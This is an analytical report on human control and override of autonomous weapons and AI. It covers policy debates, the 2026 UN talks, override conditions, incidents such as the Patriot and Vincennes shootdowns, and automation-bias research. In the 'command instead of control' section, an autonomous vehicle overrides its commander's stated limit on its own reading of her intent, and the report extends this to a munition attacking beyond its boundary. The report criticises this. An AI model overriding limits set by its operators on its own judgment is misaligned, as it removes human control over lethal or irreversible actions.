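The draft would also turn the directive's senior review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. Alongside these limits, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

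The legality of launching the captain's munition would depend largely on whether a radio link that the enemy can jam counts as a way to intervene. If the link has to work, she couldn't lawfully launch. Enforcement is another weakness, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the bill that both houses of Congress pass.

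### The British and Red Cross positions

Britain's position sounds stricter than the American one but is close to it in practice. In a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could be live supervision or limits that the user sets before launch, so the captain's munition might meet this standard.

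Britain has also said that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Under the military doctrine it published in 2017, this promise ruled out hardly any weapon an army could buy, because the doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". A House of Lords committee criticised that definition the next year as inconsistent with those of other countries. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September 2026 at which the British delegate welcomed further talks that could command broad support, but did not discuss what control requires.

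The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with firmer limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning all autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can be a military objective only because of its use, and one that carries soldiers in the morning may be taking children home by the afternoon.

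These rules make tracking easier by reducing what the machine has to detect. A weapon that attacks only radars doesn't have to classify a man with a rifle as a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, a concern that covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. But the rules don't prevent every failure in the valley, because a rocket launcher is still military by nature after its crew has surrendered or when a family is sheltering next to it.

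### What the UN experts agreed in September

Governments have discussed these positions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This meant drafting possible parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

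The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. They also confirm that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

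Late changes weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. According to in den Bosch, the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This partly overlaps with predictability, but a requirement to understand expected effects is easier to satisfy on paper than one based on measured error rates.

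The description of the weapons is broad and sometimes hard to apply. It covers a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. The GGE on LAWS's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination". Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station isn't functionally part of the weapon, but the two may well operate together. If any of several networked sensors might find the next target, it may be impossible to determine in advance which belong to the weapon.

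Sari also notes that the description depends on what a system can do, not on how an army uses it. On a literal reading, it would cover the Altius drone even if its operator approves every strike. Basing the description on capability prevents an army from avoiding the rules by issuing a standing order that it can quickly cancel. But a rule for such a weapon must still distinguish between flights where an operator approves the strikes and flights where no operator does.

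### What the November conference left open

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later 76 states supported moving to negotiations on binding rules. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, relaying Reuters) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

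Early on 21 November, the conference settled for a two-year process in which the expert group will develop an instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, expects them to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

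Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both reactions are reasonable, because the parties now have a commitment to produce a text, which they lacked before, but any party that opposed binding rules in November can do so again in 2028.

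### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command*, by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, argues for abandoning the standard of control. The paper considers it odd to build an autonomous machine and then require somebody to supervise it closely. The enemy can also jam a permanent radio link, and waiting for a human loses the speed that made the machine attractive.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose applying mission command, which many Western armies already use for people, to machines. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and her subordinates decide how to achieve it. The term "meaningful human command" comes from the 2023 proposal for advance control directives, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues use it to mean something less detailed than a list of approved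 actions. The machine would interpret the commander's intent within limits and might divide the task among other machines.

Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3%, and carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends her a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway because her purpose was to save the soldier's life. She approves the decision when the message arrives.

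A good human driver would probably have done the same, but it is a worrying precedent for a weapon. Suppose the rocket launcher in the valley drives 300 metres past the boundary and stops beside a village. A munition that reasoned as the vehicle did could conclude that the captain wanted the launcher destroyed, fail to reach her, and attack. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that can't finish within its limits to stop or get further input. The boundary also allowed the captain to understand what she was launching, so letting the munition reinterpret it undermines tracing.

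The proposal would be safer if commanders separated goals, which a machine may interpret, from limits that it may never cross. The vehicle could then choose its own detour, but the munition would have to let the launcher go. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues envisage ethical and legal guardrails, and concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines. But their model requires machines that are more autonomous than today's and can represent a commander's intent. That ability is close to what British doctrine once treated as the defining feature of autonomy. The model offers little guidance on the simpler weapons that armies already have.

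### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

Meaningful human control has no agreed definition and no technical standard, so an army could claim to have it over almost any weapon. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is at least as open to this criticism. Just Security points out that it has no formal definition either, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible. Mako and Al-Thani warn that under such a standard, oversight can become nominal when operators face too many targets.

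Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can reply that the law of war already uses vague words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, and that courts and military manuals clarify their meaning over time. They can also replace the phrase with conditions that an inspector can test, such as whether a munition disarms itself after 30 minutes and whether it records what it attacked. The ICRC's target limits and the Senate committee's list both work this way.

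The American delegation argues correctly that a single limit for all weapons would be arbitrary, because 30 minutes over an empty desert may be safer than three minutes over a market. But the limits could vary with the place and the target, and Mako and Al-Thani themselves recommend stricter requirements for riskier functions. Some of the vagueness is a political choice. Russia calls human control an important element but wants each state to decide its forms and methods, and the experts dropped the words "predictability" and "reliability", which name properties that engineers know how to test. Governments that helped to keep the standard vague have a weak case for rejecting it on that ground.

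An army is unlikely to show its logs to its enemies, however precisely international rules are worded. Enforcing those rules would therefore depend mostly on each army's own inspectors and courts.

### Would it forbid weapons that spare civilians?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce the kind of harm humanitarian law aims to prevent, though its delegate gave no figures. The argument is stronger in a case where the launcher in the valley is firing at a town and the captain can stop it with either artillery or the munition. The artillery would kill two civilians on average, and the munition 0.2. If the rules require a working link to the munition and the enemy is jamming the valley, she must use the artillery or let the launcher keep firing.

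This is a good objection to any version of the standard that always requires a human to be able to intervene. Such a rule would also prohibit some missile defences, because incoming missiles leave too little time for a person to react. The tracking and tracing conditions don't have this result, because limits set before launch can satisfy both. The ICRC's proposals would not forbid the munition either, since a rocket launcher is military by nature and the munition doesn't use people as its target profile.

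The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people is harder to defend on these grounds, because it would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ICRC answers partly that no such machine is in prospect for realistic combat. That part of the answer would fail if an army demonstrated one in the kind of fighting where it meant to use it. The ICRC would still have its other argument, that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons, modify them and use them where nobody had tested them.

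## Forms of override and the conditions they need

A captain who launches a munition over a valley where communications are jammed can't call it back, but the limits she set beforehand on its area and flight time still prevent some attacks. Setting such limits is therefore a form of override. The seven main forms differ mostly in when a person acts, and so in how much harm that person can still prevent.

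### The seven forms

| Form | What the human does | What it can undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits set beforehand | Fixes the area, time, targets or amounts before the system starts | Nothing, but it prevents actions outside the limits |
| Prior approval | Permits or refuses each action | Nothing, but a refusal prevents the action |
| Veto within a time window | Blocks an action that will otherwise go ahead | Nothing, but a veto in time prevents the action |
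| Abort | Stops an action that has begun | Only the part that hasn't happened yet |
| Manual takeover | Does the rest of the task herself | Errors that she can still steer out of |
| Suspension of the whole system | Switches it off or disconnects it | No past action, but it prevents all further ones, good and bad |
| Later reversal | Cancels a decision that has taken effect | Whatever money or a new decision can put right |

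The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, offers three of these forms. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air defence, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it (prior approval). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (a veto). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

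Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If she is distracted, a battery that needs her prior approval lets a real missile through, while one that she can only veto fires at whatever the software has labelled as hostile, including a friendly aircraft. An army that switches from one mode to the other is therefore choosing which of these errors it would rather risk.

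Stopping a system isn't always safe either, so an abort needs to leave the system in a safe state. A driverless lorry that halts in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash the abort was meant to prevent, and an air defence battery that its crew has switched off protects nobody.

### Five conditions

An override works only if the human has all of the following:

- **Time:** she can notice, understand, decide and act before the harm happens.
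- **Information:** she can see what the system is doing, and has some way to tell that it is wrong.
- **Competence:** she has enough training and recent practice to interpret what she sees and do what is needed.
- **Authority:** she may intervene without asking first, and doesn't expect punishment for a reasonable intervention that turns out to be unnecessary.
- **A control that works:** the button or order does what she thinks it does.

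A surplus of one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another. If each were present in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would be present in 59% (0.9^5). The conditions probably tend to fail together, which would raise that figure to at most 90%.

Some forms of override depend on these conditions more than others. Limits need no reaction time once the system is running, though someone must know enough to choose them well. Manual takeover needs the most competence, while suspension needs the least information because an operator can switch off a misbehaving system without knowing what is wrong with it.

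The value of information is easy to overestimate, because a second source helps an operator to catch an error only if it doesn't go wrong for the same reasons as the first. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported the same, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His sources agreed, but they may have shared an assumption.

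An operator may also have a working control but not know that she needs to use it. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had a software patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

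Controls can also mislead the people who use them, as they did on the destroyer *John S. McCain* in 2017. Its sailors tried to split the ship's controls between two consoles and moved the steering to the second one without realising it. The helmsman believed that the steering had failed, and the ship collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, according to *Machine Failing*, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy then decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

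Wei and Shu (2026) list different conditions in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They argue that human authority is real only if people can reject the system's output and trace where it came from, uncertain or serious cases go to a higher level, and no output triggers a serious action by itself. The last condition amounts to prior approval for every strike, which a missile defence can't always wait for. The list also leaves out time and competence. But Wei and Shu usefully warn that suppliers can update or withdraw a model that an army depends on. Operators who have learned one version's mistakes may then be poor judges of the next one's.

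### The time budget

Whether an operator can veto a launch often depends on how much time she has. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 10 km away, approaching at 700 metres per second. It will arrive in 10,000 / 700 = 14.3 seconds. The interceptor must launch at least 6 seconds before that, which leaves 8.3 seconds for a veto. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 4 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button, or 10 in total. The interceptor would therefore launch 1.7 seconds before she could stop it.

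Prior approval would be worse here, because the ship would have no defence while she made up her mind. There are better ways to close the gap:

- If the radar detected the missile at 11.2 km, she would have exactly 10 seconds. She would need more in practice, since 10 seconds is at best an average and some operators will be slower.
- If a clearer display cut the time to understand from 4 seconds to 2, she would finish with 0.3 seconds to spare.
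- If she could abort the interceptor in flight, she could press the button 1.7 seconds after launch and still prevent the collision, provided the interceptor hadn't reached its target.
- If the ship's officers had told the system beforehand to ignore anything slower than 400 metres per second, it would never fire at an airliner, whatever the operator did. It would also ignore slower anti-ship missiles.

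An army that claims to have a veto should be able to produce this calculation, using response times it has measured on tired crews rather than on its best operators.

### How many systems one person can supervise

The budget gets tighter when one person watches several machines. Robotics researchers estimate how many she can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

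Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a human needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can fly for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 drones. While the operator attends to one, the other four fly unattended within their 60 seconds.

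The formula overestimates how many drones she can handle. If she needs 5 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to 4. Also, when two drones need help at once, one of them gets it late.

A more serious limitation is that fan-out measures routine supervision, not override. An operator with five such drones is busy all the time. Suppose one of them proposes an attack and gives her 20 seconds to veto it. She needs 10 seconds to respond, so she has to start within the first 10. If she always finishes her current 15-second task before turning to the alert, she will start in time in only two-thirds of cases. In the other third, the attack goes ahead without a human decision, even though the fan-out formula allows her five drones. An organisation that relies on her veto must give her fewer drones than the formula allows, or have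 alerts interrupt her other work.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. Paul Scharre recounts at the start of *Army of None* that the Soviet Union was already on alert because it feared retaliation for shooting down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

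The details come mostly from interviews Petrov gave years later. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would not yet have come over the horizon. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

Petrov only just met all five conditions. He had minutes instead of seconds, because a missile from America takes about half an hour to arrive. He knew enough about strategy and the satellites to doubt the alarm for reasons that didn't depend on it. His job allowed him to report his own judgment, and the only control he needed was a telephone. He could not have launched or stopped a missile himself, and people above him would still have had to decide on a response. He withheld a confirmation, so his act was closest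 to a refusal of prior approval.

By his own account, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. People remember him because he was right, so his case is weak evidence of how often a human who overrides a machine improves the result. It does show that an override can depend on what the officer knows, since a less knowledgeable officer with the same telephone and the same few minutes might have had no reason to disbelieve the screen.

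Soviet engineers reportedly corrected the fault by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm. The reprimand could undermine the fourth condition, because the next duty officer might conclude that the safe course was to pass the warning on.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

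During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal automatically, had a fault that the crew didn't know about.

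The soldiers had about a minute to decide, which is long by the standards of missile defence. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also had no codes loaded for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq had. The army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The soldiers had time, authority and control, but lacked the information and competence to see that waiting was the better choice.

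After this, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. Hawley writes that they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare, but he had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

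The standby order was an improvised suspension, and lifting it worked as an approval to fire. This failed the fifth condition, since the control did something its user did not intend. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight, and he seems right, because the officer would have had to realise within seconds that his own order had launched it.

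The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions in 30 days, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target, even a very small error rate per flight was bound to matter. The software classified almost every aircraft correctly, but Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among the batteries' 11 engagements, an error rate of 18%. A crew that considers only the accuracy per aircraft will trust the system too much.

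Hawley had unsuccessfully warned the Army in 1992 against using the automatic mode in this way. After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly. By December 2004, the U.S. Army had reported changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. The Royal Air Force began work on a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure and a check of the signal after each take-off.

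### The *Vincennes* in 1988

The cruiser *Vincennes* had a human in the loop when it shot down an Iranian airliner. Its Aegis air defence system tracked the plane, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and its sensor data were accurate.

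The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Seven minutes passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, but Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. The airliner was climbing, but a sailor who tracked aircraft repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers's air defence adviser passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown that the airliner was climbing. The large screens that Rogers used couldn't show altitude in real time.

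Two medical officers suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the sailor's mistake. Someone who already believes that a fighter is attacking may reject readings that don't fit and perceive ones that do. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds a cause more closely related to the computer. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, but the system had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. He was correctly told that 4474 was descending, but that was the American jet. Both things may have happened, but they call for different remedies, because training in handling stress does little to prevent a mix-up of track numbers.

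The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the plane had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and hadn't answered any warnings. If Crowe was right, even a perfect display might not have saved the airliner.

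According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* watched the same aircraft climb and correctly concluded that it was a civilian airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had a more accurate picture. His silence resembles automation bias, although the machine he deferred to was on another ship.

Rogers had the authority to hold fire and a working control, and he had already declined to shoot when the plane was 20 miles away. But he lacked time, and correct information didn't reach him. Crowe recommended displays that separate crucial data from the rest and show whether a contact is climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon disciplined nobody but planned to modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically.

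### Knight Capital in 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight Capital, an American broker, had 45 minutes to stop its software but couldn't. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in the router that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of order switched that program on. The program had originally stopped once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter it relied on and didn't retest the program.

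When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders continuously. Knight made about 4 million trades in response to 212 small customer orders and lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program, but nobody treated such messages as alerts. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.

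Technicians then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too. They should have disconnected the router instead, which would have required no diagnosis. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect it from the market. The missing conditions for override were authority and a control that was ready to use.

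An automatic limit set beforehand would have stopped the router faster than any person could. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked it to a system that could block orders. Its unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

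Reversing the trades afterward helped little. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, and Knight had to close its remaining positions at a loss. The people on the other side had relied on those trades, which is a common obstacle to reversal in business.

Since 2011, an American rule on trading risk controls had required brokers with direct market access to block erroneous orders and orders above preset capital limits, and to have their chief executive certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed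 code, linked its capital limits to its orders and responded to incidents.

Since January 2018, EU rules have gone further by requiring investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Such a kill switch could have prevented most of Knight's trades if someone had been willing to press it in the first few minutes, but it wouldn't have undone the trades already made.

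### Why takeover skills fade

Drills keep operators ready to use a stop button, but their skill at taking over a task by hand is harder to maintain because they do it less often as the machine improves. Suppose an operator works 1,500 hours a year with a system that needs a takeover once every 1,000 hours. She gets one or two chances a year to practise. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, she gets one chance about every seven years.

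In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". One is that designers leave human operators the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the unusual and difficult ones, while the automation removes the everyday practice that would prepare operators for them. An operator may also have to take over partway through a task, without a sense of what the machine was just doing.

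The best evidence on whether people can take over from automation comes from aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The plane could still fly, but the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported that 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator were rusty at hand-flying but had mostly kept the skill. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and working out which instrument had failed.

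If this holds for other jobs, a drone supervisor is likely to remember how to steer long after she has stopped being good at noticing problems, so practising diagnosis would be more useful than practising the controls. According to Hawley, the Army general who asked for advice after the Patriot shootdowns had the same difficulty in mind when he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

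Airport security services counter boredom by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners watch and recording who spots them. An air defence unit could similarly insert false tracks during quiet hours, including friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as missiles. The launchers would have to be physically disconnected, because the crew that destroyed the F-18 thought they were only getting ready.

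## Human approval of machine-generated targets

Planted errors like these false tracks can also show whether an officer who approves targets is really deciding. Her approval is a decision rather than a formality only if she would probably have refused had the target been wrong.

The number of targets an officer refuses doesn't show whether he examined them. Suppose two officers each receive 500 proposed targets, 50 of which are wrong, and each refuses 45. The first studies the evidence, and all 45 of the targets she refuses are wrong. The second refuses about every eleventh proposal without looking at it, so on average he stops four or five wrong targets and about 40 good ones. If the army planted the wrong targets, it can compare how often each officer refuses wrong targets and good ones. The first refuses 90% of the wrong targets and none of the good ones. The second refuses about 9% of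 each, so his review adds delay without reducing the share of approved targets that are wrong.

### Following bad advice and missing what isn't flagged

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. For example, the software labels a bakery as a weapons store, and an officer approves the strike although she has a photograph of people queuing for bread. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, as when the software doesn't warn of a school beside a depot and the officer doesn't check for schools.

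Agreeing with a machine becomes a bias when an officer has contrary evidence, or could easily get it, and doesn't use it. When she has no other information, she does better to follow the software if it is right 95% of the time and she alone is right 80% of the time. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

### From cockpits to friend or foe

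The classic experiments come from aviation psychology in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the gauges. The researchers told the students that the gauges were always right but the aid wasn't. When the aid failed to report an event, its users missed it about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

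In a related study, Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. Despite their experience, virtually all of them shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered another sign of fire that the simulator had never shown. An officer's memory of why she approved a target may therefore be poor evidence of what she checked.

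Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a national-security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at images of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

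The curve suggests that a short introductory course could make officers trust AI too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey, so the study did not test the effects of fatigue, rank or facing an enemy.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another, which made their final decisions substantially worse. Participants had no direct way to discover that the advice was random, so some of these reversals reflected reasonable doubt about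 their own memories.

More recent studies use chatbots. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had about 20 hours of training in using AI. Half saw sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant's answers were right. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when its answers were wrong.

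These results show that people, including professionals, frequently defer to a machine even with the relevant evidence in front of them. The results don't give an error rate for targeting officers, who have more training than most participants but often less time.

### What reduced the bias

Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews made commission and omission errors as often as people working alone. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An army that relies on training and a second approver might therefore reject more bad proposals without getting better at noticing what the software left out.

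The evidence on accountability is mixed. Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability imposed by the researchers made no difference among the pilots, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Naming an officer as answerable for a strike may therefore change little unless she also accepts that checking the software is part of her job.

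Changing the order of work seems more promising. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that forced people to think before relying on an AI system, for example by making them decide before seeing its advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked them least. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance, but wrong advice still lowered it.

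The amount of work a refusal takes also matters. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a targeting officer can approve with one click but must spend 15 minutes justifying a refusal, ten refusals take two and a half hours of her shift, and she has a strong reason to find fewer mistakes.

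### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegations that human approval was a formality concern Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023. *Lavender* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, draws on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that it generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, and that the army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

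According to Abraham's sources, officers checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90% were right. The army then allowed them to use the lists without examining the evidence for each name. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. The reported check allowed an officer to refuse a target who turned out to be a woman, but it was a formality for other errors, since a policeman, a militant's relative or a man who had inherited a militant's phone would all have passed.

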